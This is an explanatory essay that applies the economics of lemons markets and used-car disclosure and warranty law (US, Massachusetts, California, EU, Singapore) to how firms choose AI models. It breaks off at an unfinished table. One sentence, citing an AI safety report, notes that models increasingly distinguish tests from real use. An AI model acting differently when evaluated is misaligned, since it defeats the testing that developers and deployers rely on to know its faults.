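# Lemon laws, "as is" sales and the disclosure of known defects in AI systems

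## What sellers know and buyers do not

In American usage, a lemon is a car that turns out after the sale to have a serious fault. Economists and lawyers now use the word for any product with a hidden defect, meaning a serious fault that a reasonable inspection by the buyer would not reveal. A car buyer can look over the paint and take a test drive but cannot see that the gearbox will fail in three months, which the owner may already know.

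The law has several ways of dealing with hidden defects in a car. A seller may offer the car "as is", with no warranty, and the buyer then bears the cost of defects found later, unless there was fraud. A warranty moves some of that cost back to the seller. Some laws require sellers to disclose defects they know about at the time of sale, and lemon laws give the buyer a refund or a replacement when a serious defect persists after a reasonable number of repair attempts. Firms that adopt artificial intelligence (AI) face a similar difficulty to car buyers, because they cannot test a model beforehand for most of the ways it may fail. But while the owner of a bad car has usually had time to discover its defects, the company that trained a model often does not know its faults either.

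### The market for lemons

*The Market for "Lemons"* (1970), by the economist George Akerlof, attributes the large drop in a car's price after it leaves the showroom to what its owner knows and buyers do not. The usual explanation had been the joy of owning something new. The buyer of a new car knows only the odds that it is a good one. After driving it for a while, she has a much better idea of its quality, but potential buyers do not. If used cars sold for the same price as new ones, every owner of a lemon would sell it and buy another new car in the hope of getting a better one. The used price therefore has to be lower, and the owner of a good car is stuck with it because nobody will pay her what it is worth.

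*Asymmetric Information*, a set of teaching slides by Hal Varian (2019), illustrates the mechanism with round numbers. A good car is worth $2,000 to its owner and $2,400 to a buyer, while a lemon is worth $1,000 to its owner and $1,200 to a buyer. Every car is worth more to a buyer than to its owner, so every car ought to be sold. If everyone could tell the cars apart, they would all sell, the good ones for between $2,000 and $2,400 and the lemons for between $1,000 and $1,200.

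Now suppose that only the sellers can tell, and that half the cars are good. A buyer who takes a car at random gets, on average,

½ × 2,400 + ½ × 1,200 = 1,800,

and she will offer no more than that. The owner of a good car will not take $1,800 for something worth $2,000 to her, so she keeps it. Buyers can work this out too. With only lemons left on offer, $1,800 is far too much, and the price settles at $1,200 or below. The lemons sell. The good cars stay in their owners' garages, although there are buyers who would gladly pay $2,400 for one if they could recognise it. Economists call this adverse selection: good products withdraw from a market because buyers, unable to tell them from bad ones, will pay only an average price.

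A few lemons do not wreck the market. Let *g* be the share of good cars. Their owners will sell only if the average car is worth at least $2,000 to a buyer:

2,400*g* + 1,200(1 − *g*) ≥ 2,000, which gives *g* ≥ ⅔.

If 70 of every 100 cars are good, buyers will pay up to $2,040 and every car can sell, but if only 60 are good, buyers will pay at most $1,920 and all the good cars leave the market. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Markets with Asymmetric Information* (2001), written for the economics prize that Akerlof shared with Michael Spence and Joseph Stiglitz, gives the general rule that sellers withdraw good products when they value them more than buyers value the whole stock on average.

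With only two kinds of car the market collapses suddenly, but with many grades of quality it shrinks in steps. In another of Varian's examples, the owners' valuations are spread evenly from $1,000 to $2,000, and each car is worth $300 more to a buyer than to its owner. The average car is then worth $1,800 to buyers, so owners who want more than $1,800 drop out. That lowers the average to $1,700, more owners drop out, and this continues until the only cars left are those their owners value at $1,600 or less. In Akerlof's own algebra, no car sells at all. He spread quality evenly from zero upwards and made each car worth half as much again to buyers as to owners. At any price *p*, the cars on offer are those worth *p* or less to their owners, and their average quality is *p*/2. Such a car is worth three quarters of *p* to a buyer, so she declines at every price.

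Akerlof did not think the real car trade looked like this. He picked cars because they are concrete and easy to understand, and he listed institutions that keep such markets working, including guarantees, brand names and professional licensing. Informed sellers might also tell buyers what they have. By the unraveling argument they all will, because buyers assume the worst about a seller who stays silent. His model establishes the narrower point that good products can disappear without any seller lying, since it is enough that sellers know something buyers do not and that buyers are aware of this.

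### When neither side can tell

If half the cars are still lemons but the owners cannot tell which either, an owner values her car at $1,500, the average of $1,000 and $2,000. A buyer values it at $1,800, so any price in between suits them both, as Johannes Wohlfart shows in *Asymmetric Information*, his lecture slides for the University of Copenhagen. Every car can be sold, because owners who don't know that their cars are good have no reason to hold them back.

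| Who can tell the cars apart | What sells, out of 100 cars | Price | Total gain from trade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyers and sellers | All 100 | $2,000–2,400 for good cars, $1,000–1,200 for lemons | $30,000 |
| Sellers only | The 50 lemons | $1,000–1,200 | $10,000 |
| Neither | All 100 | $1,500–1,800 | $30,000 |

The gain in the last column is the total, over all cars sold, of each car's value to its buyer minus its value to its previous owner. This gain is the same whether both sides know each car's quality or neither does, but it falls by two thirds when only sellers know. The loss comes from the difference between what sellers and buyers know. Akerlof noticed that trade survives in his model if both sides have the same estimate of each car's quality, even a rough one that differs from car to car. Shared uncertainty also occurs in real markets, where sellers of newer used cars have turned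 out to be about as uncertain about quality as their buyers.

Shared ignorance can still harm buyers. At a price of $1,800, half the buyers get a car worth $2,400 to them and half get one worth $1,200. The gains and losses cancel across all buyers, but each buyer who gets a bad car still loses $600. A buyer who dislikes risk will offer less than $1,800, and if she dislikes it enough she may not buy.

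The model also treats the number of lemons as fixed, though in practice someone could often reduce it. Suppose $200 of preventive work on each car before sale would cut the share of lemons from a half to a quarter, without revealing which cars they are. The average car would then be worth $2,100 to a buyer instead of $1,800, so the work would be well worth doing. But if buyers cannot see whether a seller has done it, they will still offer $1,800, and a seller who does the work loses $200. Akerlof observes that in such markets the reward for good quality goes mainly to sellers as a group, because it raises their average, and hardly at all to the seller who provided it.

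A guarantee gives the seller a reason to do the preventive work, even if she knows nothing about any particular car. Suppose she promises $1,200 to any buyer whose car proves to be a lemon. Every buyer now ends up with $2,400 of value and will pay up to that amount. The seller expects to pay out an average of $600 per car, which leaves her with the same $1,800 as before. The preventive work would cost her $200 but save her $300 by halving her expected payout.

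When the seller knows whether the car is a lemon, the same guarantee can also signal quality. The owner of a good car can offer it at no cost because she will never have to pay. The owner of a lemon who copies her sells at $2,400, pays back $1,200, and is no better off than if she had sold the car openly as a lemon. Any small extra cost of handling the claim would leave her worse off. Varian's condition for a warranty to be a credible signal of quality is that offering one on a lemon must not be worthwhile. If the seller knows as little as the buyer, a guarantee is not evidence of the car's quality, though it still determines who pays for a failure.

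Guarantees create what economists call moral hazard, where people who are protected against a loss take less care to avoid it. A driver whose car is fully covered, for example, may skip oil changes. How much a guarantee should cover therefore depends on whether the buyer or the seller can do more to prevent the failure, and that may not be the one who knew about it.

### Faults that show before purchase, in use, or never

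All of this assumes that the buyer eventually learns the product's quality. Often she does, but not with every product. Economists classify products by when buyers can judge their quality. *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) traces this scheme to Phillip Nelson and to Michael Darby and Edi Karni. Buyers can judge search goods, such as clothes, by inspecting them before purchase, and experience goods, such as wine, by using them. With credence goods, the buyer may never be sure of the quality, because she may not know what she needed or may be unable to judge what she got even after using it.

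A used car with a bad gearbox is an experience good, but the repair of that gearbox is a credence good. *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) describes a customer who can observe that her car runs again but cannot tell whether it needed a new part or a turn of a screwdriver. A mechanic can therefore do too much, do too little, or charge for work he did not do. Asking to see the replaced part protects customers against being charged for a repair that never happened, but it protects them against an unnecessary repair only if they can judge the old part's condition.

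This affects which remedies can work. Akerlof's brand names discipline sellers only if customers notice when a purchase was bad and buy elsewhere next time. Dulleck and colleagues ran a laboratory market with 936 participants in which they switched four protections on and off: liability, verifiability, reputation and competition. Liability required the seller to provide something good enough to solve the buyer's problem. Verifiability let the buyer see which service she received, so the seller had to charge the price for that service. In theory, either of these should have been enough to make the market efficient, but in the experiment liability made a great difference and verifiability made little or none. Reputation also had little influence, although it had helped in earlier experiments with experience goods. Competition lowered prices, but without liability sellers still often provided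 too little.

The result favours rules about outcomes over rules about information, with two reservations. The sellers always learned what the buyer needed, so the experiment did not test sellers who lacked that knowledge. Liability was also built into the rules of the game, so sellers could not provide an insufficient service. A real buyer has to notice the failure, prove it and make a claim, and with a credence good even noticing it is hard.

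### Choosing an AI model

Dulleck and colleagues give software provision as a prime example of a credence good. An AI model is only partly a credence good. Suppose an insurer wants a language model to sort incoming claims. The insurer can see the model's price and speed before buying it, and will learn within weeks whether it handles routine claims well. But the insurer may never learn whether the model undervalues some rare kind of claim, because nobody goes back to check.

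The company that trains the model and supplies it to others is the developer. The insurer is the deployer, the organisation that adopts the model and uses it in its own work or product. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025) uses "model" for the component considered independently of any deployment and "system" for the model placed in an application, with its instructions, data and users. Developers mostly sell models, but a deployer has to deal with how the whole system behaves.

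Buyers and sellers learn about an AI model largely from evaluations, which are structured tests of what it can do or how it behaves. The developer runs many of these before release and reports results in a system card, a document published with the model that covers its evaluations, limits and risks. OpenAI published one for GPT-5, and Anthropic published one for Claude Opus 4.1. According to *Blueprints of Trust* (2025), the section on known weaknesses is perhaps the most useful part of a system card for adopters. This section makes the card the closest equivalent in the AI market to a car seller's disclosure of known defects.

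The insurer is in much the same position as a used-car buyer. It did not see how the developer made the model, and the tests it reads about did not measure the model on the insurer's own work. *Making AI Evaluation Deployment Relevant Through Context Specification* (2026) argues that current evaluations grew out of the needs of the people who build models and give limited insight to organisations deciding whether to deploy them. In *Machine learning models and the market for lemons*, Andrew Wheeler describes a vendor who advertised the "most accurate" models for predicting patients' health to hospital systems that had no way of checking. He advises buyers to give the vendor one year of their own records, have it forecast the next year, and score the forecasts themselves, much as a car buyer might hire an independent mechanic. This works for tasks with plenty of past cases and clear right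 answers, but much less well for rare failures.

*When Life Gives You AI* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that put people in a lemons market for AI. Over ten rounds per task, participants could do the work themselves, such as spotting fake hotel reviews, or delegate it to one of ten AI systems, some of them poor. Without any information about quality, they used the systems too little when few were poor and too much when many were. Showing them each system's accuracy, which was only half of what determined its quality, improved their choices enough to offset a doubling in the number of poor systems. With full information, participants avoided the poor systems but still delegated only about 58 percent of decisions to systems that were right nine times in ten. Honest labels therefore help, even when they are partial, but someone has to know how good a system is before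 anyone can disclose it, as the experimenters did here.

Developers often don't know their own models' defects. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that reliable testing before release has become harder, partly because models more often distinguish a test from real use. They also report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 after tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Such a company knows that its model may have a defect, but not whether it does.

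AI models also differ from used cars in that all copies of a model are identical, while each car has its own history and faults. Buyers cannot get a better or worse copy of the same model, so any adverse selection has to happen between competing models. A fault that one deployer discovers is likely to matter to the others. A dealer who guarantees a thousand assorted cars can expect roughly the average number of lemons, but a developer who guarantees one model to a thousand deployers may face claims from all of them at once because of a single fault. However, identical copies can behave differently in different settings. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) reports gaps of about 5 to 20 percentage points in measured safety between one test format and another, so a fault may cause trouble for an insurer but never appear at a bank using the same model.

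A private seller may never hear of a car again after selling it, but many AI developers run the model on their own computers and let deployers reach it over the internet. These developers can gather reports of failures from all their customers and learn of defects they did not know about at the time of sale. (This is much less true of models that buyers download and run themselves.) An update from the developer may fix a fault for every customer at once, or introduce a new one into a model that an insurer has already tested carefully. Even without an update, the customers, the data and the people trying to trick the system change between one round of pre-release testing and the next. Few deployers are well placed to notice these changes. According to figures cited in *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026), fewer than half of organisations monitor their AI in use for accuracy, drift and misuse,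 and only 9 percent of small firms do.

When a firm chooses a model, the developer may thus know of faults it has not disclosed, as sellers do in Akerlof's market, but there may also be faults that nobody has found yet. The legal remedies for defective cars divide along a similar line. A duty to disclose known defects depends on what the seller knew, while a warranty, or a refund when repairs fail, can depend only on whether the product failed. The question is which of these remedies still work, and at what cost, when the seller cannot fully verify its own product.

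## "As is" sales, warranties and lemon laws

Suppose a buyer pays a dealer $12,000 for a used car with 50,000 miles on it. Six weeks and 1,500 miles later, the gearbox fails, and a mechanic quotes $3,000 to repair it. A bearing in the gearbox was already badly worn at the time of sale, but no ordinary test drive would have revealed it. Who pays for the repair depends on where she bought the car, what the paperwork contains and, under some rules, whether the dealer knew about the bearing.

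### The promise of ordinary quality

In the United States, the basic rules come from the Uniform Commercial Code (UCC), a model law whose article on sales of goods every state except Louisiana has adopted. Under section 2-314, a dealer's sale of a car includes an implied warranty of merchantability, a promise of ordinary quality that the law reads into the sale unless the seller validly excludes it. New York's text, in the New York State Senate's *Implied Warranty* (2014), applies this warranty to any seller who is a merchant in goods of that kind. The goods must at least be fit for their ordinary purposes and pass without objection in the trade under the description in the contract. The warranty exists even if the dealer promises nothing and knows nothing about the car's condition.

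The standard of ordinary quality is lower for an old car than for a new one. According to the official comments on the section, a seller of second-hand goods has only the obligation appropriate to such goods, and the price is an excellent indication of how far that obligation extends. Courts use these comments, which the D.C. Council publishes with its version of the Code, as a guide. A $12,000 car should probably have a gearbox that lasts more than six weeks, but the buyer of a $900 car with 190,000 miles on it would have a weaker complaint if the gearbox failed that soon.

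She will also need to show that the defect existed at the time of the sale, and the dealer may disagree, according to *Buying a Used Car From a Dealer* (2023), a booklet from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency. She has a good claim if a mechanic opens the gearbox and finds the worn bearing, but she will probably lose if nobody can tell why the gearbox failed.

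This proof does not depend on what the dealer knew. The dealer may offer evidence that it chose and prepared the car carefully, but only to show that the defect was less likely to be there. If the bearing was worn, that care is no defence.

Unlike a dealer's liability, which depends on the condition of the car, the liability of a neighbour selling her own car depends on what she knew about it. She is not a merchant, so she gives no warranty of merchantability and owes nothing for a faulty gearbox she believed to be sound. But the comments say that if she knows of a serious defect that an inspection would not show, good faith obliges her to disclose it fully.

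### What "as is" removes

A dealer can exclude the implied warranty fairly easily. Under Section 2-316, in the New York State Senate's *Exclusion or Modification of Warranties*, a seller can do so with a disclaimer that mentions merchantability and, if written, is conspicuous. Expressions like "as is" or "with all faults" also work, unless the circumstances indicate otherwise. The official comments, in the Hawaii State Legislature's *Comments to Official Text*, explain that in ordinary commercial usage such terms put the entire risk as to quality on the buyer. The drafters wanted to protect buyers from surprise, and a buyer who has read "as is" has been warned. The exclusion works the same way whether or not the dealer knew about a defect.

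The buyer's own inspection can also exclude the warranty, but only in part. If she examined the car as fully as she wished, or refused to examine it, she has no implied warranty against defects that the examination ought to have revealed. She counts as having refused only if the dealer demanded that she examine the car; merely leaving it on the lot for anyone to look at is not enough. Under the comments, a professional buyer ought to notice what a professional in the field would, and a layperson what a layperson would. The warranty still covers latent defects after a simple examination, and it covers defects that only testing could find if the examination left no room for testing. Our buyer's test drive therefore leaves her warranty on the gearbox intact, though the words "as is" would have removed it.

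An "as is" clause removes implied warranties but little else. If the dealer told the buyer that the gearbox had been rebuilt last year, that statement is an express warranty, and a disclaimer has no effect to the extent that it cannot reasonably be reconciled with the warranty. If the promise was only spoken, she may have trouble relying on it because of the rules that favour written contracts. The clause also does not excuse fraud, so a dealer who knows about the bearing and tells her the gearbox is in perfect order is liable for the lie.

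In 2016, the National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group, listed 15 ways around an "as is" clause in *FTC Amends Used Car Rule; How to Challenge "As Is" Car Sales*. They include state laws against deceptive practices, which can cover a failure to disclose defects, and a federal statute that sets minimum damages of $10,000 for odometer tampering. The list is for lawyers who represent buyers, so it includes arguments that are worth trying but not necessarily likely to win. Several of the arguments require evidence of what the dealer knew, which buyers seldom have.

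By NCLC's count, 32 states limited "as is" sales in some way in 2016, rather than relying on a warning alone. The District of Columbia and nine states, including California, Maryland and Massachusetts, prohibited sellers from disclaiming implied warranties on used cars and other consumer goods.

### When a written warranty blocks the exclusion

Federal law also limits "as is" sales. Before 1975, a seller could give a buyer an impressive-looking written warranty that covered very little and, in the same document, disclaim the implied warranty that covered more. The Magnuson-Moss Warranty Act of 1975 stopped this for consumer products. Under the U.S. Code's *Implied warranties* (2023), a supplier who gives a consumer any written warranty may not disclaim the implied ones. Neither may a supplier who enters into a service contract (a separately paid repair plan) with the consumer at the time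 of the sale or within 90 days after it. Any such disclaimer is ineffective.

The Act does not require anyone to give a warranty. It also lets a supplier who gives a written warranty limit the implied warranty to the same length, if that length is reasonable and the limit is conscionable and prominently worded. If our dealer gave a 30-day written warranty and validly limited the implied warranty to match, the buyer would again bear the cost of repairing a gearbox that failed in the sixth week.

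It is not entirely clear whether the ban applies to the whole car or only to parts of it. The statute refers to the product, and NCLC concludes that a dealer who gives any written warranty cannot sell the car "as is". The FTC, however, tells dealers that the ban applies to the systems covered by the warranty or service contract, and that they can disclaim all warranties on the rest. On that reading, a dealer who gave a written warranty on the brakes could still disclaim all warranties on the gearbox.

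The Act also defines a "full" warranty. Among other things, it must let the consumer choose between a refund and a replacement if the seller cannot fix the product after a reasonable number of tries. This is also the central idea of a lemon law, but sellers don't have to offer a full warranty. They can label the warranty "limited" instead, and most used-car warranties are limited.

### The window sticker

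The FTC's Used Car Rule, in force since 1985, requires dealers to display a sticker called the Buyers Guide on each used car they offer for sale. The sticker has a box for an "as is" sale, with the text "The dealer does not provide a warranty for any repairs after sale," and a box for a warranty, with blanks for the systems it covers, its duration and the percentage of parts and labour the dealer will pay. States that restrict "as is" sales have a version headed "Implied Warranties Only". The sticker also advises buyers to ask whether their own mechanic can inspect the car, to get a vehicle history report, to check for recalls and to get promises in writing.

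The sticker is part of the contract and, under the Code of Federal Regulations (2020), overrides any contract terms that contradict it. According to the FTC's guide for dealers, breaking the rule can cost a dealer up to $53,088 per violation, and Maine and Wisconsin are exempt because they have similar rules.

On the back is a list of major defects that may occur in used cars. For the transmission it includes leaks, a visibly cracked case, abnormal noise and improper shifting. The list is the same on every car, with no space to mark which of these faults this one has. The rule forbids dealers to misrepresent a car's mechanical condition, but a dealer who knows about the worn bearing can fill in the sticker correctly without mentioning it. (The FTC had once planned to make dealers disclose known defects, and abandoned the idea.)

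The last major revision, the FTC's *Used Motor Vehicle Trade Regulation Rule* (2016), kept to this approach. The agency considered requiring dealers who had already obtained a history report on a car to disclose it and provide a copy on request, but chose instead to advise buyers to get their own. A report would not have helped with the gearbox, since it may list accidents and flood damage but typically leaves out mechanical problems. The agency also reworded the "as is" statement. The old text disclaimed responsibility for repairs regardless of anything the dealer said aloud, which NCLC thought arguably misstated the law.

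In January 2024 the FTC published a broader rule on car dealers, the Combating Auto Retail Scams (CARS) Rule, which dealers' associations immediately challenged. A federal appeals court vacated it in January 2025 because the agency had skipped an advance notice required by its own procedures, and the FTC's *Revision of the Negative Option Rule, Withdrawal of the CARS Rule* (2026) formally withdrew it in February 2026. The rule mostly concerned misleading prices, worthless add-ons and charges the customer had not agreed to, so its withdrawal has little effect on the disclosure of hidden defects.

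California passed its own version in October 2025, and it takes effect on October 1, 2026. It goes further than the federal rule in one respect, because it lets buyers return most used cars costing up to $50,000 within three days, for a fee. Buyers don't have to give a reason, show a defect or prove that the dealer knew of one. But the return period is too short to help a buyer whose gearbox fails after six weeks.

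### A new-car lemon law, step by step

Buyers of new cars nearly always got a written warranty, but manufacturers usually limited it to repairs. If the repairs kept failing, an owner who wanted her money back had to sue. Connecticut passed the first lemon law for such owners in 1982, and every state now has one.

Massachusetts's law shows how they work. Suppose the car is new, cost $40,000, and has the same gearbox trouble. USLegal's *Massachusetts Lemon Laws* summarises the statute as covering defects that substantially affect the car's use, market value or safety, for one year or 15,000 miles from delivery, whichever comes first. A failing gearbox easily qualifies, unlike a rattling glovebox.

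The manufacturer then gets a reasonable number of attempts to repair it. Under the statute, that number has been reached when the same defect persists or comes back after three attempts, or when the car has been out of service for a total of 15 business days. The manufacturer then has up to seven more business days for a final attempt. California law presumes that the manufacturer has had a reasonable number of attempts, unless the manufacturer proves otherwise, after four attempts, after two if the defect could kill or seriously injure someone, or after more than 30 days in the workshop. This presumption applies only if those conditions are met within the first 18 months or 18,000 miles.

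If the last repair fails, the owner can return the car. She may accept a replacement or insist on a refund of the full price, along with costs such as sales tax and registration, less an allowance for the use she has had:

allowance = price × miles driven before return ÷ 100,000.

If she returns the car at 9,000 miles, the allowance is $3,600 and she gets $36,400 of the price back. California divides by 120,000 and counts only the miles driven before the first repair visit for that defect. If that visit was at 3,000 miles, the allowance would be $1,000, and the manufacturer could not increase it by dragging out the repairs.

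A manufacturer that refuses may have to go to arbitration, which the state runs so that owners do not need to go to court. The owner must apply within 18 months of delivery. If she wins, the manufacturer has 21 days to comply or appeal.

The manufacturer's knowledge of the defect doesn't matter at any stage of this process. It can defend itself by showing that the owner abused the car or that the defect is trivial, but not by showing that it tested the gearbox thoroughly and had no idea of the fault. It owes the same refund if it shipped a gearbox it knew to be weak. The owner's evidence is her repair orders, so she doesn't need access to the manufacturer's internal records.

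In return for this convenience, the buyer has to put up with a bad car through several repairs. The fault must also be one she can notice and describe to a mechanic, which is often impossible with a credence good.

A manufacturer that has bought a car back as a lemon knows about the defect and may want to resell the car. Some states mark the title of such a car as a lemon or a manufacturer buyback, and NCLC notes that most states have a special statute against "laundered lemons", which are returned cars resold without telling the buyer.

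In California, an owner can win a penalty of up to twice her damages if the manufacturer's violation was wilful. What the manufacturer knew does matter here, but the relevant fact is that a refund was due after the failed repairs, and knowledge of that is far easier to prove than what anyone knew about the gearbox on the day of the sale. Assembly Bill 1755 (2024) requires owners to give written notice before they seek the penalty and lets manufacturers avoid it by then settling promptly. It also bars most suits brought more than a year after the warranty expires. Senate Bill 26 (2025) confined the new procedures to manufacturers that opt in. General Motors and Ford did so in 2025, while Toyota and Tesla did not.

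The California Supreme Court narrowed the law for used cars in *Rodriguez v. FCA US* (2024). A couple had bought a two-year-old Dodge truck with more than 55,000 miles on it and part of the manufacturer's warranty remaining. The court held that a remaining warranty does not make a used vehicle a "new motor vehicle", so such buyers can enforce the warranty but cannot demand a refund or replacement under the lemon law. Massachusetts law protects more second owners. The Massachusetts Legislature's *Defective or malfunctioning new motor vehicles; sale and repair or replacement* defines "consumer" to include anyone to whom the car is transferred while a warranty still applies, though the one-year and 15,000-mile limits still run from the first delivery.

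### Used cars in Massachusetts

Our $12,000 car is too old for any of this. Massachusetts has had a separate law for used cars since 1988, according to the state's *A Dealer's Guide to the Massachusetts Used Vehicle Warranty Law*. It requires dealers to give a written warranty whose length depends on the car's mileage at the time of sale. The Massachusetts Legislature sets it at 90 days or 3,750 miles for cars with less than 40,000 miles on them. The trade newsletter Warranty Week gives the other terms as 60 days or 2,500 miles for cars with under 80,000 miles, 30 days or 1,250 miles for those with under 125,000, and no required warranty beyond that. Each warranty ends at whichever limit comes first.

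Our buyer's car had 50,000 miles on it at the sale, so its warranty lasts 60 days or 2,500 miles. Her gearbox failed after 42 days and 1,500 miles, so the dealer must repair it and can charge her no more than a small deductible. If three attempts fail, or the car spends more than ten business days in the workshop, she can return it for a refund less 15 cents for each mile driven. If the gearbox had lasted three weeks longer, she would have had only the implied warranty. A Massachusetts dealer cannot disclaim that warranty, but she would have to prove that the bearing was already worn when she bought the car.

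The mileage bands are a rough substitute for knowing a car's condition. Even if neither the buyer nor the seller knows how worn the gearbox is, both can read the odometer, and a car with fewer miles on it should last longer. The law excludes the oldest cars, presumably because a compulsory warranty would cost more than many of their buyers want to pay.

Private sellers in Massachusetts give no such warranty, but they must disclose any known defects that affect the car's use or safety (Northwestern District Attorney, 2016). A buyer who can prove that the seller knew of such a defect and did not disclose it may cancel the sale within 30 days. Our buyer would fail on both conditions, because her gearbox broke after 42 days and she has no evidence that a private seller knew about the bearing. She might still have a claim for fraud or under the Code, but she would again need to show what the seller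 knew.

### Faults that appear soon after delivery

In the European Union, Directive 2019/771 makes a business that sells goods to a consumer liable for faults that existed at delivery and appear within two years. Member states may let the parties agree on a shorter period for second-hand goods, but not less than one year. If a fault appears within the first year, the buyer doesn't have to prove that it existed at delivery, because the law presumes that it did. The seller can rebut this presumption, for instance by showing that the driver ruined the gearbox, and the presumption doesn't apply where it makes no sense for that kind of product or fault. Member states may extend the presumption period to two years. The buyer is entitled first to a repair or replacement and, if that fails, to a price reduction or refund.

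The EU's Court of Justice interpreted an earlier version of this rule in *Faber* (2015), a case about a second-hand car that caught fire four months after its sale. The buyer has to show that the car was not what the contract called for and that the fault appeared within the period, but does not have to show what caused it. So if nobody can work out why a gearbox failed after six weeks, a European dealer will usually have to pay, while an American buyer relying on the implied warranty will usually lose.

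A European dealer cannot avoid liability for a defect just by selling a car "as is". To avoid it, the dealer must tell the buyer specifically which feature of the car falls short of the normal standard, and the buyer must accept that expressly and separately. A dealer who knows that the bearing is worn can therefore sell the car honestly as one with a worn bearing. A dealer who does not know has nothing specific to disclose and remains liable, whereas in much of the United States a general disclaimer would protect that dealer.

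Singapore has had a similar rule, popularly called its lemon law, since September 2012, with a presumption that lasts six months. It covers second-hand cars, but buyers cannot expect an old, cheap one to perform like new. It has little in common with the American lemon laws, because no fixed number of failed repairs triggers it and buyers claim against the seller rather than the manufacturer.

### The gearbox under each rule

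The table assumes the $12,000 car, a $3,000 repair and failure after six weeks, except in the row for new cars.

| Sale | Who pays | Does it matter what the seller knew? |
|---|---|---|
| US dealer, valid "as is" sale | Buyer | No, unless she sues for fraud or concealment |
| US dealer, implied warranty only | Dealer, if she proves the defect existed at the sale | No |
| US dealer, written warranty for half of gearbox repairs | Dealer pays $1,500, and perhaps the rest under the implied warranty | No |
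| US dealer who lied about the gearbox | Dealer, if she proves the lie | Yes |
| Massachusetts dealer | Dealer, with a refund if repairs fail | No |
| Massachusetts private seller | Buyer, unless she proves the seller knew | Yes |
| New car in Massachusetts, same fault | Manufacturer, with a refund if repairs fail | No |
| EU dealer | Dealer, unless the dealer proves the fault arose later | No |
| Singapore dealer | Dealer, unless the dealer proves the car was sound at delivery | No |

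In most of these cases, dealers and manufacturers pay even if they never knew about the worn bearing. They can plan for this by inspecting more carefully, setting money aside or raising prices. A private seller with a single car can do much less to plan for it, which may be why the law requires her only to be honest about what she knows.

However, nearly all the stronger protections apply only to consumers. Massachusetts excludes vehicles used mainly for business from its lemon law, and California extends its law to businesses only if they are small and have no more than five vehicles. The Magnuson-Moss Act covers consumer products, and the European and Singaporean presumptions protect people who buy for private purposes. A firm that buys a fleet of delivery vans with bad gearboxes has only the rights in its contract and an implied warranty that the seller can usually exclude. Most deployers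 of AI models are also firms, so their starting point is closer to the fleet buyer's than to a consumer's.

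## What it means for a seller to know of a defect

A private seller in Massachusetts must disclose the defects she knows about, and an "as is" clause does not protect a dealer who lies about a gearbox he knows is failing. In both cases, the buyer has to prove what the seller knew. Whether the seller knew can be hard to settle even when nobody disputes the facts, because a seller may suspect a defect and decide not to check.

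Suppose a dealer takes a car in part exchange, hears a knock from the engine and suspects that the engine is bad. His mechanic could find out in an hour, but the dealer doesn't ask him to. He sells the car, and the engine fails three weeks later. Whether the dealer "knew" of the defect depends on the legal standard.

Actual knowledge means awareness of the defect itself. A dealer who only suspects a defect can therefore keep quiet under a law that makes sellers disclose what they actually know.

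The law attributes constructive knowledge of a defect to a seller who had facts from which a reasonable person would have concluded that the defect existed. An engine knock may not be enough, since some knocks are harmless. But if the previous owner had told the dealer that a garage wanted to replace the engine, a reasonable person would have concluded that the engine was defective, and the dealer could not defend himself by saying that he didn't realize it.

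A seller is deliberately ignorant if he thinks a defect is likely and avoids finding out so that he can keep saying he doesn't know. A dealer who tells his mechanic to keep away from the engine for this reason is deliberately ignorant, but one who meant to have it checked and forgot is not. Criminal courts often treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge. A buyer would still need evidence of the dealer's motive, which the dealer is unlikely to have written down.

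Under a duty to inspect, the law lists what a dealer must check, and he is liable if he doesn't check it, whatever his suspicions or motives. A dealer who sells a car without checking it breaks this duty whether or not he heard it knock.

When people say that a seller "should have known" of a defect, they may mean that he should have inferred it from the facts he had, which is constructive knowledge, or that he should have looked for more facts, which amounts to a duty to inspect. The Federal Trade Commission spent more than a decade on a rule for used-car dealers, and much of the argument was about whether it could hold dealers to constructive knowledge without in effect requiring them to inspect.

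### From compulsory inspection to no duty at all

The Federal Trade Commission's *Trade Regulation Rule; Sale of Used Motor Vehicles* (1984) traces the rule to 1973, when the agency's Seattle office recommended that dealers inspect their cars, disclose any defects, and guarantee the parts in which they found none. Congress then directed the Commission to write a rule on used-car warranties, and in 1978, after hearings in six cities, the staff proposed mandatory inspections. Dealers would follow a set procedure to check each major system of a car and mark it "OK" or "Not OK". For a fixed number of days after the sale, they would have to repair any defect the buyer reported in a system they had marked "OK".

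Dealers objected to the cost, which the staff estimated at $15 to $30 a car for those who did not already inspect. They also argued that an "OK" was effectively a warranty, and Congress had forbidden the Commission to require warranties.

In February 1979, the independent dealers' association proposed, as a counter-offer, that dealers disclose "significant known defects" (quoted in Mulock, 1981, *The FTC's Used Car Rule*, a briefing for Congress updated until 1983). The association meant defects the dealer personally knew about, excluding cosmetic and minor ones. Dealers would also disclose anything they found in a state-required safety inspection. The association made this offer when a tougher rule looked likely, but it accepted that buyers with the same information as the dealer could bargain for a fair price.

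The Commission rejected compulsory inspection that October and turned to an optional version, in which a dealer who had not inspected a system could say so. The column for this was at first headed "We Don't Know". Some commenters on the draft found that unflattering, and the staff suggested "No Rating" instead. In April 1981 the Commission dropped this version too.

In August 1981 the Federal Trade Commission unanimously adopted a duty for used-car dealers to disclose known defects. Dealers did not have to inspect their cars, but they had to list on the window sticker certain major defects they knew of. A dealer counted as knowing of a defect if he had obtained information that would lead a reasonable person, under the circumstances, to conclude that the car had it. The information might come from an inspection, a previous owner or the seller at an auction. Independent dealers had offered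 to disclose what they actually knew, but the Commission adopted this broader standard, known as constructive knowledge.

Both dealers' associations fought the rule. In 1980 Congress had given itself the power to veto the Commission's rules, and it first used that power in May 1982, by 69 votes to 27 in the Senate and 286 to 133 in the House. According to the campaign group Public Citizen, 175 of the 206 House co-sponsors had received money from the larger association, the National Automobile Dealers Association (NADA). In July 1983 the Supreme Court held the veto power unconstitutional, which revived the rule. By then the Commission's chairman opposed the duty to disclose defects, and within three weeks of the ruling the commissioners voted 3 to 2 to reconsider it. In November 1984 they issued a rule that required the sticker but not the disclosure of defects, over the dissent of Commissioner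 Patricia Bailey.

| Version | What the dealer with the knocking engine would have had to do |
|---|---|
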